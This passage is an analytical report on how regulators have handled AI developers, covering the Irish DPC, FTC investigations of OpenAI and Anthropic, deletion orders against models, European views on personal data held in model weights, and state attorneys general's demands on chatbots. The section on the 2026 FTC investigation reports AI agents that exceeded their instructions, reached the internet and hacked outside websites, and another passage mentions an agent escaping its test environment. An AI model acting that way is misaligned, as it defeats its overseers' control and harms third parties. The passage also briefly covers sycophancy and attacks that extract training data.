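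X was not the only company interested in such data. On 4 December the Data Protection Commission (DPC) announced that several global technology companies had planned to train on private messages that their agents or similar tools could reach. *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools* (2026) reports "clear commitments" from those companies not to do so. Several have also promised not to train on especially sensitive data, such as health information, though talks on that continue. The DPC did not name the companies or fine them.

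This is probably the strongest example of a European privacy regulator changing training plans in advance. These companies gave up a source of data before using it, whereas in the X case training had already begun. The loss may matter commercially, because private email contains a lot of the ordinary office work that developers want agents to learn. It could also slow the improvement of agents a little. But the DPC's authority comes from European law, and it is unclear from its statement whether the commitments cover people elsewhere. Developers can also pay people to produce examples of office work, or ask people for consent to use their email.

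EU lawmakers may weaken the DPC's leverage. If Parliament accepts the member states' proposal on legitimate interest, the next company in Meta's position will have a stronger defense when a regulator objects to training on public posts. The change would probably help companies less with training on private messages, since people's reasonable expectations count in the current test and Ben could hardly have expected this use. It also would not settle X's duty to tell its users what it was doing.

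### DeepSeek

Italy's block on DeepSeek is the harshest measure still in force. Cross-Border Data Forum attributes it to the company's failure to engage with GDPR requirements. OpenAI engaged immediately after its own ban, so much of the difference in outcome comes from how the two companies responded.

A block like this can keep a service out of a national market for a long time, at least officially, but it does little to restrict the technology. DeepSeek trains its models in China and publishes the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone with suitable hardware can run a copy without using the company's service.

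### Effective pressure or guidance without enforcement?

Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) sees its record as proof that a regulator can get results without a formal case. Its *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026) describes a voluntary system in which companies discuss new products with DPC staff before launch, while the design can still change. The DPC dealt with about 180 AI products and services this way between 2021 and 2025, according to Linkomies in *Ireland DPC prioritises AI and prepares to issue a report*. In 2025, it initiated 200 of its 352 direct dealings with technology multinationals, which covered AI and other matters. The DPC says this work has significantly improved compliance, as Woollacott (2026) reports in *Ireland's DPC reports a 'significant' increase in AI-related engagements*.

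The regulator is assessing its own performance here, and outsiders see little of what passes between it and the companies. Still, Meta's pause and the commitments on private messages are real changes, and they came far sooner than a fine would have. A fine might also have achieved less, because Meta could have paid it, appealed and carried on training.

Critics argue that regulators have written a great deal of guidance on AI training and enforced almost none of it. Cross-Border Data Forum makes this criticism too, although it gives the DPC credit for the Meta and X cases. Informal deals improve particular practices, but they set no precedent and don't clarify the rules for the rest of the industry. Critics also say Ireland is soft on the companies it hosts. PPC Land cites noyb's figure that Ireland has collected only 0.6% of the fines it has nominally imposed on major companies, with billions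 still under appeal. The DPC is plainly willing to issue fines, having imposed €4.04 billion since 2018, including €530 million on TikTok in 2025, but companies have less reason to fear a fine if they expect years of appeals.

X is the best test of the two views, because the DPC has confronted it over training data three times. X gave an undertaking in 2024, came under formal inquiry in 2025, and by November 2026 was training on other people's information gathered by its agent. The DPC got a quick result in the first and third cases, so its pressure does work on the practice it is examining, but it does not seem to have made X more cautious about the next one. A reasoned decision on the 2024 posts, with a fine, might have done that, and might also have deterred the companies that were planning to train on private messages.

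The DPC's informal method involves a public authority before a product launches, which would be valuable for managing catastrophic risk. But at present the DPC asks about personal data. It had 295 staff at the end of 2025 and a budget of about €29 million, which also has to cover oversight of hospitals, charities and school security cameras. Testing whether a model can help someone make a weapon would require different expertise and probably a different law.

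## What came of the US Federal Trade Commission's investigation of OpenAI?

The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), a non-profit research group in Washington, asked the FTC on 30 March 2023 to stop OpenAI from releasing any more commercial versions of GPT, the family of models behind ChatGPT. The Garante acted against ChatGPT the same day. OpenAI had launched the newest version, GPT-4, about two weeks earlier.

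In its complaint, *In the Matter of OpenAI* (2023), CAIDP asked the FTC to investigate the company and find that the release of GPT-4 had violated section 5. CAIDP also wanted independent experts to assess GPT products before each release and throughout their life, a public system for reporting incidents, and new rules for the whole generative AI industry. These measures would have constrained development by affecting when OpenAI could release a model and who tested it first.

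CAIDP complained about bias, risks to children, poor privacy and false answers. It also quoted GPT-4's system card, OpenAI's description of the model's risks, on the spread of weapons, cheaper cyberattacks and the possibility that more capable models will seek power. OpenAI had hired forecasters, who predicted that delaying GPT-4 by another six months would help to avoid a dangerous race between developers. But CAIDP conceded that existential risk, the danger that AI destroys humanity or its future, "falls outside the realm of the FTC's legal authority".

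CAIDP's best legal argument was that OpenAI knew about the risks, released the model anyway and tried to disclaim responsibility through its usage policy. FTC staff had written that same month that warning customers about misuse was hardly enough, and that companies should build protections into their products. CAIDP's case was weaker on injury, because section 5 requires substantial harm that has happened or is likely, and CAIDP mostly cited warnings about what GPT-4 might do. Its claim that a chatbot's false answers are themselves "deception" was also weak, since OpenAI had said publicly that GPT-4 makes things up.

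The day before, the Future of Life Institute, a group concerned with extreme risks from technology, had published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training models more powerful than GPT-4. CAIDP's general counsel, Marc Rotenberg, had signed the letter, and CAIDP cited it in support of its complaint. But the complaint asked the FTC to halt commercial releases, not training, so OpenAI could have continued to build GPT-4's successor.

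### What the FTC asked

By 18 May the FTC had not acknowledged the complaint, according to CAIDP's account of the case, *In the Matter of OPEN AI* (2023). CAIDP filed a supplement on 10 July. Three days later, the Washington Post reported that the FTC had sent OpenAI a civil investigative demand, and it published a leaked copy.

CAIDP says the investigation was a response to its complaint and that the FTC's questions closely follow the complaint. The topics do overlap, but the FTC had other reasons to act, since ChatGPT's data breach was public and several foreign regulators were already investigating. The supplement is unlikely to have mattered, because the agency could hardly have prepared its demand in three days. The demand ran to 20 pages, in which the law firm Foley & Lardner counted 49 questions and 17 categories of documents.

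The FTC was investigating whether OpenAI had handled privacy and data security unfairly or deceptively, and whether it had broken the law in relation to "risks of harm to consumers, including reputational harm", according to Akin Gump's *Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Opens Investigation into OpenAI* (2023). The second question covers false statements about real people, which Olejnik and noyb were complaining about in Europe.

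The FTC also asked OpenAI for much of what someone testing models for dangerous behaviour would want to know, according to summaries by Alston & Bird, Frankfurt Kurnit, LexBlog and SiliconANGLE (2023).

| Stage | Questions about consumer matters | Questions a safety evaluator would also ask |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Does OpenAI remove, filter or anonymise personal information in its training data? | What data did it use, how did it get them, and did it review their content? Who was involved in training, and what part did human feedback play? How does it retrain a model to make a new version? |
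| Before release | How does it keep personal information out of the model's answers? What does it tell the public about its products? | Which risks did it identify during training? How does it assess risk and safety before releasing a new model? |
| After release | How did it respond to the breach of 20 March 2023? What complaints has it received? | How does it filter, audit and moderate outputs? Have attackers used prompt injection (hidden or malicious instructions that manipulate a model)? |

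In the question most relevant to catastrophic risk, the FTC asked OpenAI to "describe in detail the policies and procedures" it followed to assess risk and safety before a release. An evaluator might start with the same question, but would then ask for the test results and try to reproduce them, because a company can write a good procedure and not follow it. None of the summaries mentions a question about weapons or loss of control. A full answer on the risks OpenAI had identified should still have covered both, though it would partly have repeated the system card.

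OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, complained that the request had started with a leak but wrote that "of course we will work with the FTC", Search Engine Journal reports.

### No public outcome

The 2023 investigation appears to have produced no public lawsuit, settlement, order or closing letter. CAIDP filed another supplement in November 2023, and the privacy group EPIC submitted its own complaint, *In re OpenAI* (2024), in October 2024. Neither seems to have led to any public action.

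Most of the FTC's cases end in consent orders, but many investigations never become cases. ArentFox Schiff's *Leaked FTC Civil Investigative Demand to OpenAI Provides a Rare Preliminary View* explains that investigations often end without action and only sometimes with a closing letter. The FTC may have found no violation by OpenAI, found one but doubted that it could win, or never formally finished the investigation. It almost certainly did not obtain a binding settlement, because it publishes its consent orders for comment. OpenAI kept selling GPT-4 and released its successors without the independent assessments that CAIDP had wanted the FTC to require.

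Politics may have played a part. On the day news of the investigation broke, Republicans in Congress accused the FTC's Democratic chair, Lina Khan, of harassing Twitter and suing large technology companies arbitrarily, according to Fortune (2023). Republican senator Ted Cruz then challenged the investigation in a letter to Khan, published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2023). He asked whether the FTC planned to evaluate the data used to train language models, and requested written answers by 25 September. But the change of president in January 2025 cannot be the whole explanation, because Khan's FTC had 18 months after the demand to bring a case or settle, about as long as the Garante took between its emergency order and its fine.

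### The AI Action Plan and the Rytr order

In 2025 President Trump removed the FTC's two Democratic commissioners. That July, in its AI Action Plan, his administration told the agency to review its past orders and seek to change or cancel any that "unduly burden AI innovation". It also told the FTC to review investigations begun under the previous administration, which would have included the one into OpenAI if it was still open.

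The first order to be set aside was against Rytr, a small company that sells an AI writing assistant. The FTC had accused Rytr in September 2024 of offering a feature that could produce detailed customer reviews with no regard for accuracy. Rytr settled, and that December the FTC banned it from selling any AI service for writing reviews. Two Republican commissioners dissented. One of them, Andrew Ferguson, objected that under the same theory, the makers of pencils, printers and anything else someone might use for a false advertisement would also be breaking the law.

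A year later Ferguson was chairman, and he and the only other commissioner set the order aside. The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* rejects both of the original accusations. The first was that Rytr had supplied others with the means to deceive. According to the new order, this theory has worked in three situations:

- a supplier provides marketing material that is itself deceptive;
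- the product is inherently deceptive;
- the supplier knows, or has reason to know, that a customer will use the product to break the law.

The original complaint said that some users had generated hundreds or thousands of reviews, but not that anyone had published a false one. On the second accusation, unfairness, the FTC also found no adequate evidence that consumers were likely to suffer substantial injury, or that any harm would outweigh the tool's benefits.

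On these facts the reversal is defensible, because a ban should rest on more than the possibility of misuse. But the reasoning would make it harder to use section 5 against a frontier developer whose model might help someone make a weapon, since the developer could correctly say that nearly all its customers use the model for something else. Hogan Lovells' *In rare move, FTC sets aside Rytr Order for burdening AI innovation* concludes that the agency will now require evidence of consumer harm before calling a practice unfair.

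The order leaves room to hold a developer liable if it had reason to know a customer was planning a crime, and the FTC promised to keep pursuing companies that deceive consumers about what their AI can do. Ferguson's comparison with pencils applies only to misuse by customers, not to cases such as an AI agent breaking out of its developer's own test environment.

The case is unusually clear evidence that enforcement depends on who holds office, because the Commission's majority changed between the two decisions while the facts and the statute stayed the same. The order lasted about 12 months, whereas FTC orders normally run for 20 years.

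### Companion chatbots

The new leadership still supported some scrutiny of AI. In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta, Google and xAI, to answer questions about chatbots that act as companions. It used section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it compel information for a study without accusing anyone of breaking the law. The three commissioners, all Republicans, approved the orders unanimously.

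The FTC asked how the companies monitor for negative impacts before and after deployment, how they approve the characters their chatbots play, and how they inform users about risks. It also asked how they enforce age limits and use personal information from conversations, according to its press release. Commissioner Mark Meador wrote that chatbots endorsing sexual exploitation and physical harm were a threat "of a wholly new order".

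The questions about testing before deployment might have been useful to safety evaluators, but their purpose was to protect children and teenagers. The orders also came too late to explain the first safeguards, since Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI was already introducing parental controls and Meta was already blocking its chatbots from discussing suicide and self-harm with teenagers. OpenAI more likely acted because of a lawsuit by the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide after talking to ChatGPT. The FTC does not appear to have published any report from the study. Several states have since sued over harm to chatbot users.

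### Using the FTC Act against state AI laws

As part of his effort to limit state regulation of AI, the president also signed an executive order in December 2025 directing the FTC to explain how section 5 overrides state laws that "require alterations of the truthful outputs of AI models", according to Arnold & Porter (2026). The FTC proposed a policy statement on 1 July 2026 and took comments until the end of that month.

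The FTC's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) argues that consumers expect accurate answers from AI systems, so a company that secretly steers the answers towards some other goal may be deceiving them. It applies this even to a company that is trying to obey a state law, and gives Colorado's AI law as an example. If a company can't obey both federal and state law, federal law prevails. Steptoe, a law firm, points out that the statement is framed as guidance, not a rule.

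The FTC weakened its argument by accepting that a company may be able to avoid deceiving anyone by being honest about what its model aims to do. A company could then follow Colorado's law and say so, and the two laws would not conflict.

Critics of the policy went further. State Attorneys General (2026) argued that state and federal law can coexist and that removing unlawful bias improves a model. EPIC (2026) said the FTC has no power to override state laws. EFF (2026), a digital rights organisation, objected in a joint comment with other groups that the policy would violate free speech by having the FTC judge which AI outputs are accurate enough.

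The proposal would probably do little damage to safeguards against catastrophic risk. It allows developers to block illegal content and prevent cyberattacks (Spencer Fane, 2026). It is less clear whether they could refuse to explain how to grow a dangerous pathogen, because much of that information is legal to publish, but a developer that openly announces such refusals should be legally safe. California's SB 53 mostly requires developers to publish safety frameworks and report incidents, so it has little to do with altering a model's answers.

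### A second investigation

On 30 September 2026 the FTC confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over possible risks to consumers. CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* (2026) dates the start to that summer, so this investigation appears to be separate from the 2023 one. The companies had recently disclosed that their AI agents had gone beyond their instructions, got onto the internet and hacked outside websites, according to Associated Press' *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers* (2026).

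OpenAI and Anthropic received formal demands from the FTC on 14 October. Each is more than 50 pages long and covers security incidents and safeguards, as well as marketing and privacy, according to an Axios report based on an unnamed source and relayed by Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026). The FTC also plans to make top executives testify. It intends to request information from METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, according to a CBS report relayed by Bot Mutiny's *FTC Confirms Probe of OpenAI, Anthropic Over Consumer Risks* (2026).

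These demands concern catastrophic risk much more directly than those of 2023 did. The FTC is now asking about actual loss-of-control incidents, and METR's staff could help it judge the answers. The investigation is also hard to explain by party politics alone. Within a year of cancelling the Rytr order to protect innovation, the FTC was demanding safety records from two of the country's leading AI developers. It confirmed the investigation a day after technology leaders signed a voluntary AI accord at the White House, according to *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms* (Ruberry, 2026). A new administration can therefore change which harms the FTC pursues without ending its interest in AI, and developers cannot easily predict which harms it will pursue.

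### What an investigation can do without a penalty

Even an investigation that ends without a public result requires the company to collect documents, and its lawyers and managers to describe its practices to an agency that could later sue. If a company has no written procedure for testing models before release, being asked for one is a good reason to write it. Other developers also learned what the FTC might ask them when its questions to OpenAI leaked in 2023, and law firms passed the questions on to their clients.

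There is no public evidence that the FTC's investigation changed how OpenAI trained or tested its models. OpenAI's answers to the FTC remained confidential, so outside researchers could not check its account of its safety procedures or use it to prepare for dangers. The investigation's effect on other developers' incentives probably faded, because more than three years had passed without a penalty.

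The FTC's threat is also weaker than it looks. ABC News noted that the agency's investigations can lead to civil penalties, but the FTC can't obtain them for a first violation of section 5. A settlement could still hurt OpenAI, because the agency has made smaller companies delete algorithms. But OpenAI can reasonably hope that the officials who opened the second investigation will also leave before it ends.

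## Can a regulator order a frontier model to be deleted?

The FTC has used algorithmic disgorgement, also called model deletion, against smaller companies. Ordinary disgorgement makes a wrongdoer give up the profits of a wrong. *Beyond Algorithmic Disgorgement* (Lee, 2025) gives the example of an embezzler who puts $100,000 of an employer's money into a property that rises in value to $150,000. The employer may be entitled to the whole property, not just the $100,000. The FTC extended this reasoning to data. If a company deceives people to get their data and trains a model on it, deleting only the data leaves the company with the model, which may be why it wanted the data.

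### The FTC's deletion orders

In November 2019 the FTC issued its first order to delete algorithms, against Cambridge Analytica, a British political consultancy. The company's app had collected profile information on more than 50 million Facebook users after promising not to collect anything that could identify them. The FTC ordered the company to delete the data and any algorithms that came from them "in whole or in part". Cambridge Analytica had already shut down and did not contest the order, so nobody argued about whether the FTC had the power to make it.

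| Company and year of order | What it had to delete | What is known about the system's size | How the order came about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge Analytica, 2019 | Facebook data and any algorithms derived from them | Data on over 50 million people; size of the algorithms not public | Unopposed FTC decision |
| Everalbum, 2021 | Face data taken without consent, and models trained on users' photos | A face-recognition tool for a photo app and business customers; size not public | Settlement |
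| WW (formerly Weight Watchers) and its subsidiary Kurbo, 2022 | Children's data collected without parental consent, and models built with them | A weight-loss app for children aged eight and over; size of any models not public | Settlement |
| Rite Aid, 2024 | Shoppers' photos and videos, and any models derived from them | Cameras in shops in several cities; unclear whether any such models existed | Settlement |

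Wilf-Townsend (2025), in *The Deletion Remedy*, notes that the FTC's complaints give little detail about the models. He infers that Cambridge Analytica's and Everalbum's models were fairly specialised tools that depended heavily on the data in question. They were almost certainly tiny compared with a frontier model. He cites an estimate that GPT-4 cost about $78 million to train.

By settling, the companies also gave up their chance to contest the FTC's case. Akin Gump's *FTC Requires Company to Delete Proprietary Algorithm* reports that Everalbum neither admitted nor denied the allegations. By March 2025, Lee had counted at least nine settlements with deletion terms since the Cambridge Analytica order. One, with the camera maker Ring, excused the company from deleting a model if doing so was "technically infeasible".

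The largest technology companies have fared better. In 2019 the FTC fined Google over children's data on YouTube but let it keep the algorithms trained on that data, and it let Facebook keep its face-recognition technology. Both cases came just before the Cambridge Analytica order, so they are weak evidence of how the FTC would treat a large company now. But in 2023, when the remedy was well established, the FTC still let Amazon keep voice-recognition models trained on improperly retained recordings of children, requiring only that it stop using such recordings for future models. Texas asked a court to make Meta destroy any algorithm trained on Texans' faces without their consent, but the 2024 settlement did not include this.

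In January 2025, South Korea's privacy regulator ordered Alipay, a Chinese payment company, to destroy a model that estimated how likely customers were to run short of money. Alipay had built it with data on about 40 million users of another payment service, who had not properly agreed to this use. That same month, the FTC included deletion terms in settlements with two data companies, Mobilewalla and Gravy Analytics.

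In 2026 the FTC settled with the owner of OkCupid, a dating site that had given users' photos to the AI company Clarifai. The settlement included a 20-year order but no fine, according to ComplexDiscovery. Clarifai certified to the FTC on 7 April that it had deleted three million photos, and on 16 April it told a member of Congress that it had also deleted every model trained on them, ComplianceHub.Wiki reports. It is unclear whether the FTC had required Clarifai to delete the models. The models were face-recognition systems that estimated traits such as age and race, and Clarifai had obtained the photos in 2014, according to ChatAI's *Clarifai Deletes 3 Million OkCupid Photos After FTC Settlement* (2026). The deletion came 12 years later, seven years after the FTC began investigating.

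None of these cases appears to have involved a large language model, and the FTC's 2023 investigation of OpenAI has not led to a deletion order. Private plaintiffs have asked courts for such orders. The New York Times, in its copyright suit against OpenAI, asked for the destruction of all GPT models that incorporate its articles, and a mother who sued the chatbot company Character.AI over her son's suicide also asked for model deletion.

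### Wrongful data and harmful use

Lee argues that "algorithmic disgorgement" has come to mean two different remedies. Law professor Margot Kaminski explains the distinction in a 2025 review for Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship. Data-based deletion applies when a developer obtained a model's training data unlawfully. Use-based deletion applies when a model is hurting people, even if the developer built it lawfully. Use-based deletion is therefore more like a product recall, where a carmaker has to fix faulty brakes even if it did nothing wrong in designing them.

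The Rite Aid case has elements of both. The pharmacy chain had used face recognition to spot suspected shoplifters, and the FTC accused it of doing so without reasonable precautions. In one incident, staff stopped a Black woman because the system had matched her to an entry describing "a white lady with blonde hair". The FTC's complaint was about how Rite Aid used the images, and did not allege that it had collected them illegally. But the deletion order covered models derived from shoppers' images, and not the system that had misidentified people, which Rite Aid had acquired from outside vendors. A separate term directly addressed the harm by banning Rite Aid from using face recognition for five years.

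Lee doubts that either kind of deletion is often a good remedy. Many businesses may build products on one model, so deleting it would hurt companies that did nothing wrong. The wrongdoer might be just one of the businesses using the model, and might lose little. She points out that recalls usually escalate, from warning labels and small repairs up to a halt in production and refunds. But she accepts that complete removal may be justified if the offence is egregious or "the magnitude of the potential harm great". An AI-assisted pathogen would surely qualify, if a regulator could show that the model made one likely.

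### Is deletion out of proportion?

Wilf-Townsend objects that the FTC's usual wording amounts to a "no bad bytes" rule, which requires deleting the whole model if any of its training data was unlawful, however little that data contributed.

Suppose Tarn, the invented developer, spends $500 million training a model on documents that each contribute equally. If one document in ten was unlawful, the unlawful documents account for $50 million of the model's cost. If one in a million was unlawful, they account for $500. An order to delete the model would cost Tarn the full $500 million in both cases, which is ten times the unlawful share in the first and a million times in the second.

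The second case is closer to how developers train frontier models. OpenAI reportedly trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens, which are words or parts of words. Wilf-Townsend calculates that the complete works of Shakespeare would make up about 0.000009% of that. If training on Shakespeare had been illegal, the rule would require OpenAI to delete GPT-4, even though the model would have been about as good at translation or programming without Shakespeare's works. Illegally training on a single 500-word blog post would have the same result. Anyone with a small claim could then threaten a developer's whole business and demand a settlement far larger than the harm.

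Training documents do not all contribute equally to a model. A few thousand laboratory protocols written by experts might contribute more than millions of forum posts. Researchers have methods for estimating what particular data contributed, but this is still difficult. Kaminski objects that making courts do it would give up one of the remedy's main advantages, that nobody has to put a price on anything. Wilf-Townsend thinks a rough estimate would be enough, since one novel clearly accounts for very little of GPT-4's value.

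Supporters of the remedy answer that its harshness deters violations. A company that can keep its model after paying a fine may decide that breaking the law was profitable. Rohit Chopra, then an FTC commissioner, welcomed the Everalbum order because it made the company "forfeit the fruits of its deception", as World Privacy Forum reports. The argument is stronger for the FTC than for most regulators because the FTC has so little power to fine. Kaminski suggests that Chopra and his colleague Rebecca Slaughter may have been building a replacement for the monetary remedies that the agency lost in 2021.

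Deterrence can also justify a penalty much larger than the gain, because regulators miss many offenders. If they catch one in ten, the penalty has to be about ten times the gain to make breaking the law unprofitable. At that detection rate, deleting Tarn's model would be about right if one document in ten was tainted. If one in a million was tainted, deletion would be proportionate only if regulators caught one offender in a million. Wilf-Townsend accepts that low detection rates can justify a penalty that is some multiple of the harm, but not an unlimited multiple.

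The deterrence argument therefore works well for a company like Everalbum but badly for most frontier models. The main exception is deliberate wrongdoing. Wilf-Townsend says courts should consider how much the company was to blame, what harm the model would continue to cause, and whether a milder order would be enough. He compares an innocent developer to a landowner who mistakenly builds slightly over a neighbour's boundary. If removing the building would be very expensive, courts usually let it stand and make the landowner pay the neighbour. A developer that knowingly trained on stolen medical records could expect much less sympathy.

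As of 2025, no court had ruled on when model deletion is appropriate. Wilf-Townsend thinks the FTC could seek it as an injunction, in which case a judge would weigh the interests of both sides and the public. A frontier developer could afford to fight the order in court, and would have far more to lose by settling than Everalbum did.

### What European regulators can erase

In Europe, the power to order deletion depends partly on whether the model itself contains personal data. According to the EDPB's Opinion 28/2024, training data can remain "absorbed" in a model's weights even if the original text is no longer recognisable. The EDPB considers a model anonymous only if, for every person in the data, there is an insignificant risk both that someone could extract their personal data directly from the model and that a query could reveal it, intentionally or not. Regulators have to consider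 every method that people are reasonably likely to use to obtain the data, and may expect a public model to withstand more attacks than one that only employees can reach.

Some models can never qualify as anonymous, such as one tuned to imitate a particular person's voice, or one designed to answer questions about individuals from its training data. For any other model, the developer needs evidence of anonymity and can't merely assert it. A frontier chatbot would probably struggle to qualify, since it can usually give a famous politician's date of birth correctly.

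Even if a model fails, deletion is meant to be a last resort, which the opinion contemplates only if the developer cannot erase just the data it used unlawfully. The authority can consider whether retraining could fix the problem. The authority does not need to wait for anyone to request erasure.

The opinion could also affect a developer's customers. A company that uses someone else's model should check that the developer did not build it unlawfully, and it cannot easily claim ignorance once a regulator or court has found an infringement. Losing European business customers as a result might cost the developer more than a fine.

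Hamburg's data protection authority (HmbBfDI) had taken nearly the opposite view five months earlier, arguing in *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024) that a language model stores no personal data. Before training, software breaks text into tokens, so the name "Mia Müller" becomes "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller". The model learns how often such fragments follow one another in different contexts. None of the fragments is about Mia Müller, and in the authority's view neither are the statistics that connect them.

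On Hamburg's view, people can demand correction or erasure of what a chatbot produces, but not of anything in the model. Training still has to comply with the GDPR, but if the developer breaks the law during training, others can lawfully use the resulting model. A regulator could therefore punish the developer but not order the model deleted.

Hamburg's argument from fragments is weak, because a medical file is about a person even though its individual letters are not. Hamburg responds that a model captures general patterns, not records of individuals, and that a correct answer may be a coincidence. That is plausible for a little-known person's birthday, but not for long passages that a model repeats word for word. Google researchers extracted more than 10,000 such passages from ChatGPT, as Wilf-Townsend reports, and researchers have obtained names and addresses from language models in the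 same way. Hamburg replied that such attacks take disproportionate effort and may be illegal, so the law should disregard them. The EDPB noted that users can also get personal data out of some models by accident.

Bloomberg Tax's *Personal Info in AI Models Threatens Split in US, EU Approach* (2024) called Hamburg's finding controversial, though Denmark's regulator had said something similar in 2023. Germany's federal privacy commissioner has since sided with the EDPB on the technical point, stating that language models can reproduce personal information verbatim from their training data (BfDI, 2025).

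No European authority appears to have ordered the deletion of a large language model. Italy's Garante, which had the strongest case against OpenAI, did not try to order it.

### Retraining, unlearning and filters

A regulator that found deletion excessive could order a milder remedy, the most thorough being to retrain the model without the tainted data. Retraining is expensive (by one estimate, training Google's Gemini Ultra cost $191 million), and it works only if the developer knows which data to leave out. Developers often get datasets from others, who may describe the contents incorrectly, and developers can't realistically trace every item. Copies of the same text may also appear in many places on the web.

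Machine unlearning would let a developer avoid retraining the whole model from scratch. In one approach, the developer divides the data into groups before training, trains a separate component on each group, and combines the components' answers. If a document later turns out to be unlawful, the developer retrains only the component that learned from it. This does not fit frontier models well, because developers usually train them as a single system on all the data. The alternative is to adjust the finished model until it stops producing the unwanted material. A related technique, model editing, targets broader knowledge, such as an artist's style.

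According to Wilf-Townsend, these methods still had significant flaws in 2025. They did not remove information completely, and they made models worse at other things. Hamburg's authority also pointed to side effects, citing an experiment in which Anthropic altered how one of its models represented the Golden Gate Bridge. The chatbot then kept bringing up the bridge, even when nobody had mentioned it. Anthropic was strengthening a concept rather than deleting one, but the result illustrates how a change to a model can affect unrelated answers.

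Removing personal data from a model is also hard to verify. If a model no longer gives a person's address when an inspector asks for it, the address may be gone, or the model may still produce it when someone words the question differently. An inspector can try thousands of questions without ruling this out.

Output filters are much cheaper than training a new model, and they leave the existing one unchanged. They can stop a chatbot from repeating someone's address, but anyone who gets a copy of the model can run it without them. Filters therefore probably can't make a model anonymous in the EDPB's sense, since the board wants regulators to consider direct access to the model too. Fine-tuning can also discourage some answers, for far less than a new model would cost.

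The European Data Protection Board treats filters and unlearning as measures that may help a developer justify its use of personal data. Most disputes over a frontier model would probably end with the developer promising to filter and suppress personal data, and the model would stay in service.

### Would deletion reduce catastrophic risk?

Data-based deletion depends on how the developer obtained its training data, not on what the model can do. Suppose a developer has one model that can guide a novice through making a pathogen, trained entirely on textbooks and papers it paid to use, and another that writes advertising copy, trained partly on stolen emails. A regulator could order the developer to delete the advertising model on this basis, but not the dangerous one.

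Even if the dangerous model was trained on stolen emails, Tarn could retrain it without them, and the new model would probably know just as much about pathogens. The order would have delayed Tarn by some months, but its rivals would have carried on in the meantime. Tarn might also have used the old model to write training material for its successor, so some of the old model's abilities could survive its deletion. The FTC's phrase "in whole or in part" might also cover the successor, but no court appears to have decided this.

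A deletion order also has little effect once a developer has published a model's weights. Wilf-Townsend gives the example of Meta's Llama models, where an order against Meta would not bind the many people who hold copies or the tens of thousands of developers who have built software on them. The FTC did make Rite Aid tell companies that had received its images to delete any models based on them, but those companies were not parties to the settlement, and it is unclear what would have happened if they had refused. Courts have even less power over copies in other countries.

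A regulator might also win a deletion order against a frontier model only after its developer has retired it. Clarifai deleted its models seven years after the FTC began investigating, while developers replace their best models within months.

Deleting every copy of a model has one safety advantage over banning its use. If Tarn only has to stop selling the model, the weights stay on its servers, where a thief could copy them or an employee could put them back into service.

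The orders are also a useful precedent, though not a binding one. Settlements do not oblige a court to agree with the FTC, and no one contested the Cambridge Analytica order. But the orders have made it normal for a regulator to require a company to destroy a trained model and certify that it has done so. A regulator that wanted a dangerous model withdrawn could therefore seek a remedy that has been used before.

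Use-based deletion would fit that purpose better, because it is based on the harm. The EU's AI Act, which is separate from the GDPR, already lets authorities order AI systems to be withdrawn or recalled. In the United States, the FTC's reversal of the Rytr order suggests that the possibility of misuse would not be enough to justify deletion.

A model's danger might still matter in an American case about data. A judge deciding whether to grant an injunction normally considers the public interest, which Wilf-Townsend says can count for or against deletion. If Tarn had trained on stolen emails and its model could also help someone make a pathogen, a judge might order deletion because of the risk to the public, even if the emails alone would not have been enough. The EDPB's list of factors gives less support for considering that risk because it concentrates on the people whose data was used,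 though the list is not exhaustive. In both the US and Europe, the regulator would need to know what the model could do, and a privacy investigation does not normally test for that.

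## What have state cases over harm to chatbot users changed?

In December 2025, a group of US attorneys general asked 13 AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, to have recall procedures ready for dangerous chatbots. In their letter, Attorneys General (2025), they cited reports linking chatbots to suicides, a murder, poisonings and hospital stays for psychosis. Pennsylvania Attorney General's *AG Sunday Leads Coalition of 42 Attorneys General in Letter* (2025) lists 42 signatories from states and territories, including Florida and five of the eight states that sued OpenAI together in October 2026.

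### What the attorneys general asked for

The attorneys general were worried about sycophantic and "delusional" outputs. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of truth or the users' welfare. The attorneys general define a "delusional" output as anything false or likely to mislead, including a chatbot pretending to be human, which is broad enough to cover ordinary mistakes.

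They argued that their states' laws require companies to warn users of risks, keep defective products off the market, avoid unfair or deceptive practices and protect children's privacy. They added that many states' criminal laws punish anyone who encourages a crime, and that a person needs a licence to give mental health advice. They asked all 13 companies to commit to 16 safeguards by 16 January 2026.

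| What the attorneys general asked for | Does it resemble frontier-safety practice? |
|---|---|
| 1. Policies on sycophantic and delusional outputs, and training in them for people who rate a model's answers | Partly |
| 2. Safety tests before release | Yes |
| 3. Proven recall procedures, for products whose dangerous outputs the company cannot stop | Yes |
| 4. Permanent on-screen warnings | No |
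| 5. Policies against manipulative design | No |
| 6. Decisions on model safety kept separate from revenue | Yes |
| 7. Named executives responsible for safety, and performance reviews that count it | Yes |
| 8. Independent audits open to regulators, child-safety assessments, and outside testing before release with freedom to publish | Yes |
| 9. Public logs of incidents and fixes, including changes to training | Yes |
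| 10. Notices to users who received harmful outputs | No |
| 11. Public reports on training data and on where a model may be biased, sycophantic or delusional | Partly |
| 12. Safety test results published before launch | Yes |
| 13. Complaint channels for users, and protection for staff who raise concerns | Yes |
| 14. Blocks on outputs that encourage grooming, drug use, violence or self-harm on children's accounts | No |
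| 15. A published protocol for when to alert mental health professionals, police or parents | No |
| 16. Conversations suited to the user's age | No |

People who work on catastrophic risk would recognize half of these. The eighth, on outside audits and testing, goes further than California's SB 53. A company could meet all 16 without checking whether its model helps people make weapons, since the tests are for flattery and false statements. But once a company has outside auditors and a working recall procedure, it can use them for any kind of dangerous model.

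The letter could not compel anyone to act. Six of the signatories have since sued OpenAI, so whatever the company told them evidently did not satisfy them.

### Florida's suit

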